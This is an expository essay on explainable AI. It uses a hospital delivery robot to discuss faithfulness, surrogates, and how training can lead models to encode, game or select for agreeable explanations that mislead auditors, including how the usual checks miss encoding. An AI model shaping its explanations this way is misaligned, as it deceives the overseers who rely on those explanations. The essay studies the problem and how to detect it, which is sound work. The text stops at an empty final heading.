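# Can a learning agent come to shape the explanations that are produced about it?

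## What an explainer is and what a faithful explanation would be

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to account for what trained models do. Most such models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that use numbers set by training, and nobody can tell a model's reasons from those numbers. So researchers run a second procedure on the model, which may produce a list of important inputs, a small decision tree or a sentence. A doctor or regulator then reads this output. The practice is now common. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists uses in neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics and medicine, among other fields. But the second procedure has its own inputs and often its own objective, and nothing guarantees in advance that its output matches how the model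 works.

### A robot, a corridor and a ramp

A delivery robot carries parcels across a hospital. On every trip it reaches a junction where it can continue along a corridor or turn up a ramp. Its camera image of the corridor and the reading from a scale under the parcel together make up the *state*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and in this robot it is a neural network. The network learned the rule through reinforcement learning, rather than having it programmed by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, arrives in a new state, receives a reward, and learns to maximize its total reward (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The robot earns reward for quick deliveries and loses it when a parcel slides off. The *learner* is the policy together with the training process that changes it.

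Suppose the trained network outputs 1, for the ramp, when the image shows a crowd and the parcel is light, and outputs 0, for the corridor, in every other case. The engineers do not know this rule. They see the robot turn up the ramp, and whatever method they run to find out why is the *explainer*. If they look at a single junction and ignore what comes after it, the policy is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. This is convenient because the best-known explanation methods began with classifiers.

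### Three ways to set up an explainer

In *post hoc* explanation, the engineers wait until training is over and compute an explanation of one decision from the finished network. Methods differ in the access they need and in their objectives. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, assume no knowledge of the model's insides, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) note in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, while gradient methods need the network itself. LIME minimises an approximation error around the chosen input, whereas a gradient method evaluates a derivative without optimising anything.

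Or they can fit a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy over many states and that people then read in its place. They log ten thousand trips and train a small decision tree to predict the robot's action. The fitting procedure has access to the logged inputs and actions and to nothing inside the network. It aims at agreement: a tree that reproduces the network's action more often counts as a better tree, by whatever route it gets there. Saulières's survey lists 34 works that build surrogates of policies, half of them using decision trees. (Another 54 do without a separate explainer and train a policy that people can read directly, such as a set of rules.)

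The remaining arrangement trains the explainer together with the model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) describes a version for text in which one network, the generator, picks out a few words, and a second, the encoder, predicts the label from those words alone. Training adjusts both at once, and the chosen words serve as the explanation. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) writes out what the pair minimises: the encoder's expected prediction error plus a penalty

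Ω(z) = λ₁ · max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ₂ · Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| / (L − 1).

Here L is the length of the text and z is a string of ones and zeros that marks the chosen words. The first term applies a penalty once the chosen share of the text exceeds d. The second term counts the switches between chosen and unchosen words, so it favours whole phrases.

In the robot, a co-trained explainer would pass on a few patches of the camera image and perhaps the scale reading, the route network would choose a route based on those, and the delivery reward would train both. The explainer has access to the whole input and, through the training signal, to how each selection affects the route network's success, which it is optimised to increase. No term rewards it for selecting patches that mean the same thing to an engineer as to the route network. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to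 Explainable Models* (2026) puts methods that add an explaining component to reinforcement learning in a separate category from readable policies and from explanations of finished policies.

### LIME, SHAP and gradient maps

All three methods produce an *attribution*, which scores each input feature's contribution to one output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution as a vector with one entry per input dimension.

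LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by tampering with the input. Take the image at the junction and cut it into patches of similar pixels. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, feed them to the model and record the outputs. Then fit a linear model that predicts the output from the pattern of surviving patches, with more weight on copies close to the original. Its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

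Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The model under study is f, the original input is x, and z is an altered copy of x. The string z′ records which pieces of x remain in z. D measures distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and Ω (a different penalty from the one above) keeps g simple, in practice by allowing only a fixed number of non-zero coefficients. The method uses only f's outputs, so it works with any model. But many of the copies are off-distribution inputs, such as a corridor with grey patches floating in it, which a robot would never encounter.

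The method can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One prediction relied partly on the words "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

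SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between the model's output here and its average output. Begin with every feature unknown, reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output moves at each step, and average over all possible orders:

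φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores and the average output add up exactly to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution that has this property, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution as large or larger. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people estimate the scores. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression as LIME does, but with different weights.

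A gradient map is simpler and needs only one backward pass through the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and plotted its size as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most.

The robot's rule is simple enough to apply all three methods by hand. Suppose the reference case is an empty corridor and a heavy parcel, where the output is 0. SHAP adds the crowd and the light parcel in both possible orders. Each time, the first changes nothing and the second moves the output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets one half. LIME gives each a coefficient between one half and one if it fits an intercept and samples all four combinations equally often. The exact value depends on how heavily it discounts distant copies. The gradient is zero for the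 parcel's weight and for every pixel, because a rule that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat on either side of the jump.

None of these answers is mistaken. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight explanation methods, including the ones that produced these answers, all fit a simple model to the original model's behaviour around an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. The paper also proved that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, unless the model being explained is as simple as the explanation.

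Even when such scores are correct, an engineer who knows nothing else about the model may have no firm basis for predicting its next decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions on other inputs that were still possible given the model's output alone. For tabular data, they proved that gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP fails it if the model could be any decision tree. Both pass if the engineer can assume the model is simple enough, for example a shallow tree.

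### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

A *faithful* explanation, in Oh and Jin's wording, correctly reports which features the model relies on, or more generally what it computes. Faithfulness concerns the model, not the world, so an explanation can correctly say that the robot took the ramp because of the crowd even if the ramp is slower. *Fidelity* is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. For a policy, this share depends heavily on which states are in the distribution. *Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds the explanation, whether or not it is true. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues criticize papers for using one term for several quantities, but they treat faithfulness and fidelity as one property themselves.

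The robot example shows why they need separate names. Suppose the corridor is busy and most parcels are light, so the robot chooses the ramp on most trips.

An explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful. Suppose the hospital adds a text generator, trained on explanations that human porters wrote, which prints "the ramp was the shorter way to this ward" after each trip up the ramp. Visitors find this convincing. But the robot's network has no information about distances, and a rule that picks the shorter way agrees with the robot's choices about as often as a coin flip would. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use generators of this kind as their example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

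Fidelity can also be high on its own. Suppose the depot keeps light parcels on low-numbered shelves, visiting hours fill the corridor, and the trip log includes shelf numbers and times. A surrogate tree might match 97% of the logged trips by predicting that the robot takes the ramp during visiting hours with anything from shelves 1 to 40. But the network receives neither the time nor the shelf number as input, and a nurse who hears "because it came from shelf 31" will be baffled. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a grimmer example, in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, and a surrogate reproduces its predictions fairly well by using race.

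Whether a faithful explanation can still make wrong predictions depends on how much it covers. Suppose that one morning the corridor is empty, but low sun strikes a glass door at the far end, the part of the network that detects crowds responds to the glare, and the agent takes the ramp. "It took the ramp because of glare on the door" is a faithful explanation of that trip, even though it sounds like an excuse. As a general rule (ramp when the door glares, corridor otherwise), it gets most trips wrong. A complete account of the whole policy can't be faithful and still predict wrongly, because a description that got every step right would also reproduce every output. Rudin concludes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, which would make the original unnecessary.

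Rudin concludes that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, and that a surrogate that agrees with its model 90% of the time is wrong a tenth of the time. The surrogate may be wrong more often than that, because it can agree with the model while using different features. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses information, but they reject an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness because any method will fail it on some input. They want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space. Detecting whether an explainer is drifting away from its model also requires degrees, since under an all-or-nothing standard the explainer would fail both before and after the drift.

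Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from the stricter explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. Post hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness, according to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). But networks with similar outputs can work differently inside. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. A hundred variants of each all scored at least 96%, so their outputs hardly distinguish them. Their internal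 representations differ much more clearly. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting designs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. Anyone can measure this, but the result depends on which inputs count as related. The shelf-number tree fails if they include a light parcel moved from shelf 31 to shelf 90, because the robot still takes the ramp. The tree passes if they are drawn from the ordinary log, where shelf and weight go together.

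### Several correct explanations of one model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. At the level of the goal, the robot took the ramp because ramps save time when corridors are full. At the level of the algorithm, it took the ramp because one part of the network detected a crowd, another detected a light parcel, and a third combined the two. At the level of the machinery, it took the ramp because of millions of multiplications. All three explanations can be true of the same trip. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) likewise point out in *Interpretable machine learning* that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of one model, and that these can be consistent with each other.

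Two different explanations can therefore both be true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, yet posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, "the crowd detector was active" and "there was glare on the door" are compatible. But the claim that the network checks the weight first and ignores the image for heavy parcels conflicts with the claim that it always runs both checks in parallel.

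A real conflict between explanations is harder to settle than to spot. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched it exhaustively for explanations. Several different sub-networks reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Two rival algorithms matched its internal states perfectly when the researchers intervened on those states, and each matched in more than one place.

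## Drift, encoding, manipulation and gaming

If several explanations fit a network equally well, the network alone does not determine which one people read. The choice may depend on a method's default settings. It may also depend on a training signal or on someone's preference for one explanation, and then the explanation can stop matching the model without anybody noticing. The terms drift, encoding, manipulation and gaming cover the ways this happens.

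*Drift* is a loss of faithfulness that occurs when the learner or its inputs change and the explainer is not updated to match. It involves no pressure on the explanation. For example, the engineers fit a decision tree to the delivery robot's policy in March, the robot keeps learning, and by June the tree describes a policy the robot no longer follows.

*Manipulation* occurs when a person deliberately alters a model to change its explanations but not its behaviour. A vendor whose robot neglects one ward could retrain the network until LIME points to the crowd in the corridor, even though the robot still neglects that ward.

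*Gaming* is a change in the learner or its explanations that training favours because the explanations affect the training signal, and that does not make the explanations more faithful. Suppose visitors rate the sentence the robot displays after each trip, and their ratings count towards its reward. If they like "the ramp was the shorter way", training will make the robot display it more often, even though the network still has no information about distances.

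*Encoding* occurs when an explanation conveys the answer through a convention between co-trained models rather than through its apparent meaning. In the co-trained version of the robot, the explainer could pass on a patch of ceiling when the ramp is the better choice and a patch of floor when it isn't. The route network would learn the code and choose well, but an engineer looking at the patches would conclude that the robot navigates by ceiling tiles. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that jointly trained explainers can learn such codes.

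Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the idea a statistical definition. Write v for a set of inputs that the explainer might select, x_v for their values, and E_v for an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly v. An explanation encodes if, with some positive probability, it shows values a for which the label y still depends on E_v:

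y ⊥̸ E_v | x_v = a.

In words, the explainer's choice of these inputs carries information about the label that the inputs themselves lack. In their example, an explainer for a diagnosis shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Anyone who knows this rule can diagnose from the explanation as accurately as from the full medical record, even though neither height nor hair colour has anything to do with pneumonia. The definition does not mention joint training, so it also covers codes written by hand.

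Two questions do most of the work of telling the four terms apart.

| | Does the explanation affect training? | Did a person aim at the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | No |
| Encoding | Yes, through the other model's success | No |
| Gaming | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Sometimes, if the person uses training to do it | Yes |

Encoding and gaming get the same answers because they describe different aspects of the same event. Encoding concerns how the answer is transmitted, and gaming concerns why training favours the change. A code that arises by chance in joint training is both, while the pleasing sentence about the shorter way is gaming without a code. Neither requires the network to intend anything, and the intention involved in manipulation is a person's.

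### A score for the explanation in the objective

In the simplest case where explanations affect training, the training process maximises a sum:

total = task score + λ · explanation score.

The number λ sets how much the explanation score counts toward the total. Suppose policies A and B both score 0.90 on deliveries, and their explanations score 0.4 and 0.8. At λ = 0, both totals are 0.90 and training favors neither policy. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.94 and 0.98, so training favors B. This is true whether or not B's explanation is more faithful, because the total includes the explanation's score, not its faithfulness. Training would still favor B if its delivery score fell to 0.87, since its total would be 0.95.

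A lot therefore depends on what the score measures. Visitors' ratings measure plausibility. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a score much closer to faithfulness. The researchers insert a word or phrase into a question, check whether the language model's answer changes, and reward the model when its explanation mentions the insertion if and only if the answer changed. This score still measures only one observable sign of faithfulness, so a model could earn the reward without fully explaining how it reached the answer.

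### When there is an incentive to control the explanation

The explanation can affect training without appearing in any formula, so it helps to have a general method for finding the connection. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw decision problems as *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has a node for the decision, a node for the utility that the agent maximises, and nodes for the other relevant variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. (An arrow into the decision marks something the agent can observe.)

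An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its influence on X matters to its utility. To test this, imagine that X responds to some alternative decision d while everything else responds to the actual one. The incentive exists if the expected utility would then differ under every optimal policy:

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect the reward.

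Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions, perhaps by making people angrier and easier to predict. They remove this incentive by basing the reward on predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes don't affect the reward.

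In the robot's diagram, the decision is the choice of policy. If the engineers compute explanations after training and do nothing with them, an arrow runs from the policy to the explanation, but none leads on from there to the reward. There is then no incentive for training to control the explanation, though the explanation may still change as a side effect, as it does in drift. A positive λ completes the path to the reward and so creates that incentive. A node for faithfulness would lie on a path to the reward only if the score depended on faithfulness, and visitors' ratings need not. If they don't, there is no incentive to make the explanation faithful, even though there is one to control it.

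An explanation can also affect reward through the people who read it. For example, a nurse might read "crowd in corridor" on the robot's display and clear the corridor before the next round, making later deliveries faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so the display is then on a path to reward even though nobody scores explanations. *MONA* (2025) applies the theorem of Everitt and colleagues to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has them only over the current step. This method would remove the path through the nurse but leave another if the overseer reads the explanation before approving.

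These diagrams show where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, and a learner may not act on it. Their accuracy also depends on whether the arrows are correct.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied that last gap in learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

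One of their tests asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often exploited the effect, although the loss function had not changed. In another test, without an outer loop, three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly took actions that increase reward only at the next step, even though its settings gave later rewards no weight.

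The same thing could happen with explanations. Suppose engineers train each robot on the delivery reward alone, with λ = 0. Every month they compare twenty robots, keep the ones with the tidiest explanations and copy them over the others. This selection pushes the networks' weights towards tidy explanations, as a gradient would but more slowly, even though no individual training run does.

### The argument that learners will shape their explanations

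The case for expecting this in practice has four premises:

1. Models that behave alike can receive different explanations.
2. Training sometimes presses on the explanation.
3. Optimisation finds the unfaithful solutions.
4. The usual checks miss them.

The argument needs all of them, and people can dispute each one separately.

**Different explanations for similar models.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. How much the members differ depends on who built the set. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two tools that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. They took the feature that the largest share of near-equal models ranked among their most important, and measured how far that share fell short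 of 100%. For AutoGluon the shortfall was close to zero on most datasets when they admitted only models very near the best, and for H2O it was much larger. (A shortfall of zero is modest comfort, since it requires agreement on only one feature.)

Two models can "behave alike" on every possible input or only on ordinary ones. If their outputs match on every possible input, they must receive the same gradients, and the same LIME and SHAP scores apart from sampling noise, because these methods depend only on how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. These methods can therefore give different explanations for models that behave alike only when the models agree on ordinary inputs and differ on others. Two models may also get different explanations because they work differently, and then both explanations can be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a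 well-defined question, so disagreement between explanations doesn't make the answer arbitrary. To decide whether anything has gone wrong, researchers would take models whose inner workings they know and check whether an explanation can change while the part it describes stays the same.

**Pressure from training.** This premise clearly holds for some systems. Cheah and colleagues reward explanations directly, and a co-trained explainer exists only because its selections help another model. But it clearly doesn't hold for a finished network to which someone later applies SHAP, at least if nobody retrains or replaces the network because of the result. The argument therefore can't cover all learners. To find out whether it covers a particular one, an auditor would need development records that show whether any explanation influenced the reward, the training data or the choice of which version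 to keep.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, proved a result about selectors and predictors that are trained together. The usual loss adds a penalty of λ for each selected feature, and the predictor receives a fixed value, often zero, for each omitted feature. On the robot's trips through a crowd, the route depends only on whether the parcel is light. The selector can omit the scale reading for every light parcel, and the route network can treat a blank as "light". The routes stay the same but the pair avoids the penalty for one feature on those trips, so the total loss is lower than if the selector always included the reading. If seven parcels in ten are light, the explanation can omit the weight on seven of ten such trips, although the weight mattered on all of them.

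The theorem shows that such a solution exists and beats the intended one, but Ellinson and colleagues note that training may never reach it. In their experiments, training often came close, with important features missing about as often as the theorem allows. When they kept joint training but replaced each omitted value with a random draw from that feature's usual values, omissions no longer stood out and they saw no leakage.

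There is a more general result about imperfect targets. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. A cleaning robot illustrates it. Its owner values all three rooms equally but rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by the robot's reward, and loses by the owner's values. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, safe pairs that avoid both exceptions do exist.

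The proof does not cover the case where J₁ is faithfulness and J₂ is the explanation score. It applies to rewards that add up over states and actions, whereas faithfulness is a relation between a text or a list of scores and a computation. Hackability also means only that a reversal is possible, not that training will produce one.

Some training has made explanations more faithful. Cheah and colleagues raised the correlation between what influenced an answer and what the explanation mentioned from near zero to as much as 0.664. They checked whether the models had simply shortened their explanations or copied the question wholesale, and concluded that neither accounted for the gain. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models without rewards, using constructed explanations that name the words with the most influence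 on the prediction. The premise that optimising explanations makes them unfaithful is therefore too strong. Optimisation can produce unfaithful explanations when the scoring method allows them, and how often it does so is an empirical question.

A good experiment would measure faithfulness at several values of λ, including zero, using a measure that is never used in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a criterion for interpreting the results, which is whether the policy that scores best on the proxy scores worse on the true reward than a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref). Here the reference would be the model trained at λ = 0. If the explanation score rises with λ while the independent measure falls below that model's level, optimisation has produced an unfaithful solution.

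Common checks on explanations can miss encoding. Puli and colleagues built an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label copies a nine times in ten when c shows heads, and copies b equally often when c shows tails. An explainer shows whichever coin the label copies but never shows c, so it conceals the input that determines which coin that is. Two common checks, ROAR and FRESH, remove the inputs in the explanation and measure how well the remaining ones predict the label. Here the remaining inputs predict it no better than chance, so both checks give the explanation the highest score. A third check, EVAL-X, measures how well the displayed values predict the label by themselves. A perfect EVAL-X score does rule out encoding, but if an explanation may show only one coin, EVAL-X scores this explainer higher than one that always shows c. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation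 Benchmarks* (2023) also produced encoded explanations that EVAL-X failed to catch, using nothing from the model except its predicted labels.

To detect encoding, Puli and colleagues devised a score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. It can therefore catch encoding that the usual checks miss. Tests based on prediction are also somewhat reassuring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that language models' explanations of themselves help observers predict the models' behavior on average. But it also records "highly misleading" cases in which an explanation led every observing model to the wrong prediction. To find out how far to trust a check, researchers could plant explanations they know to be unfaithful, train a model to score well on the check, and count how many of the planted explanations the check still catches.

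### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a surrogate tree matches the robot's network everywhere except in the lift lobby, where the tree is always wrong. The lobby makes up 10% of the states in the trip log, so the tree's fidelity is 90%. The robot then learns to turn before reaching the lobby, the engineers refit the tree to include the new turn, and fidelity rises to 100%. The network's behaviour in the lobby hasn't changed, so the tree will be wrong again if a blocked corridor forces the robot back there.

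This is possible because a policy helps to choose the states on which people judge its surrogate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In that notation the fidelity of a tree g is

P[g(s) = π_θ(s)], with s drawn from D(θ),

and training can raise it by changing where the robot goes as well as by making its choices easier to imitate. Krueger and colleagues' recommender that drives away unpredictable users is the nearest published relative.

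If fidelity counted towards the reward, the detour is gaming. If the robot avoids the lobby because lifts are slow, the detour is none of the four, because nothing put pressure on the explanation and no faithfulness was lost. The two robots could behave identically, so telling them apart requires retraining with λ = 0 and checking whether the detour disappears. If an engineer designed the detour deliberately, that would not be manipulation either, since manipulation requires the behaviour to stay the same. A hospital that cares only about ordinary rounds still benefits, because the tree predicts the robot on all of them.

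The other case is a developer who trains twenty policies with nearly equal delivery scores and keeps the one with the most agreeable explanation. If each policy independently has a one-in-ten chance of having an explanation the hospital likes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Woźnica and colleagues use the term x-hacking for selecting a model for its explanation instead of its predictive merit. *X Hacking* (2024) observes that automated tools make such models easy to obtain, "deliberately or not".

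Those last words decide the classification. A developer who wants to mislead the hospital has aimed at the result, so the choice is close to manipulation. The fit is imperfect because nobody altered a model, and near-equal scores do not guarantee the same behaviour on every trip. A developer who discards models with odd explanations as quality control has not aimed at that result. The selection is then part of the training process and favours agreeable explanations, which makes it gaming. The twenty models and the survivor would be the same in both cases, so only evidence about the developer could distinguish them. The survivor's explanation might also be perfectly faithful to the survivor, but the hospital would have no way of knowing that nineteen other robots, equally good at deliveries, came with different explanations.

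## Surrogates that match behaviour and miss the computation

The hospital that ends up with the surviving robot will probably never examine its network. Staff will instead read a surrogate, most likely a decision tree, fitted on states that someone has to choose. That choice affects both how well the tree imitates the robot and how good the imitation looks when measured.

### Fitting a tree to a policy

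The simplest method is to fit the tree to a log of the trained network's own trips. This goes wrong if the tree steers the robot. Suppose the tree makes one mistake and enters a crowded corridor. The network would have taken the ramp, so the log has no states from the middle of a crowd, and the tree's next choice is close to a guess. That guess may take the robot even further from the states in the log.

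An older algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) deals with this by collecting data in the situations the imitator reaches. As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes it, DAgger runs the current imitator, adds the new traces to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole collection, and repeats. The network supplies the labels, so when the tree gets the robot stuck in a crowd, the engineers look up what the network would do there and train the next tree on that action.

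Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees and called the result VIPER. They wanted to prove safety properties, which is much easier for a tree than for a neural network, so explanation was not their main concern. The first round of VIPER runs the network, and each later round runs the newest tree. The algorithm labels the visited states with the network's actions, adds them to the collection, and fits a new tree to a weighted sample of it. At the end it keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. The weight of a state s is

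ℓ(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the network's expected total reward from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The weight is therefore the reward the network would lose by making the worst mistake in s. If a wrong turn loses 10 points of reward at a crowded junction and half a point at an empty one, each crowded state appears in the sample 20 times as often as each empty one. If 2% of the logged states are crowded, they make up about 29% of what the tree learns from.

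The method worked well on small problems. Trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes balanced a pole on a moving cart and played the Atari game Pong perfectly, using a symbolic description of the screen instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, although they first had to lengthen the paddle slightly because their verifier had found a counterexample.

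But the weighting depends on reward. A state where every action earns about the same gets almost no weight, so the tree can be wrong there and lose almost no reward. A hospital that only wants its parcels delivered can accept those errors, but they make the tree less helpful to an engineer who wants to know why the robot keeps to the left of an empty corridor.

Bastani and colleagues also proved that, of two imitators, the one that agrees with the network more often can perform worse. In their example, one imitator always moves left and the other always moves right. As the task gets longer, the share of states where the first disagrees with the network shrinks towards zero, yet it scores nothing because its rare mistakes lose all the reward. The second scores less than one point below the network, even though its share of disagreements doesn't shrink.

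### Fidelity and the states behind it

On a set S of recorded states, the fidelity of a surrogate g to a policy π is

F = (1/|S|) · Σ 1{g(s) = π(s)},

where the sum runs over the states in S, and 1{…} equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used this measure on three video games. They trained networks with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, and ran each network for 1,000 episodes per game. They then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to every state the network had visited. In LunarLander, where a craft fires its engines to land softly between two flags, the tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression agreed with it in 73.0%. When the surrogates flew the craft themselves, the tree got 45.6% of the network's return and the logistic regression got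 198.4%. The surrogate that agreed more often therefore flew much worse, as the theorem about left and right allows.

Qian and colleagues concluded that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This makes sense for someone who plans to replace the network, but return is a poor guide for someone who wants to explain it, because a surrogate that gets twice the network's return must be doing something the network doesn't do.

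High fidelity also means little when a network's behaviour is trivial to match. In both Atari games that Qian and colleagues tested, the A2C network chose the same action in every recorded state. A tree with a single leaf therefore matches the network's action in all 173,506 states in the Ms. Pac-Man log, and the researchers rightly call these A2C cases uninformative.

*ReShap* also reports scores for its full trees but shows diagrams of trees cut to a depth of three. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because its trees can have so many nodes that a person can trace the rules behind an action but couldn't work out the action unaided. In the Atari games, even a short tree is hard to interpret because it splits on conditions such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", and the features are sixteen unnamed numbers that an image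 network computes. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out actions from a tree, but graded the answers against the tree's own output. This measures whether people can read the tree but doesn't test whether the tree describes the network.

The robot shows how much depends on the set S. Suppose it works in a quiet wing, and the engineers log 1,000 states at the junction. The network chooses the corridor in 980 of them and the ramp in 20. The tree agrees on all the corridor states and on 6 of the ramp states, so its fidelity is 986/1,000, or 98.6%. On the ramp states alone it is 30%. A tree with one leaf that always predicts the corridor would score 98%, so all of this tree's splits together add only 0.6 points. (The 30% is itself a rough figure. With 20 independent states, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.)

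Now the hospital extends its visiting hours, the corridor fills up more often, and ramp states make up 30% of the log. If the tree still matches 30% of those, its fidelity is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79.

Fidelity has dropped by almost twenty points, although the network and the tree both choose exactly as before in every state. The robot can also cause such a drop itself, without any decision by the hospital. If it learns to leave the depot an hour later, when the lifts are free, it will reach the junction at a busier time and take the ramp more often, even though its rule at the junction is unchanged. Its own choices would then lower its surrogate's fidelity, whereas the detour around the lift lobby raised it.

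### When the policy keeps learning

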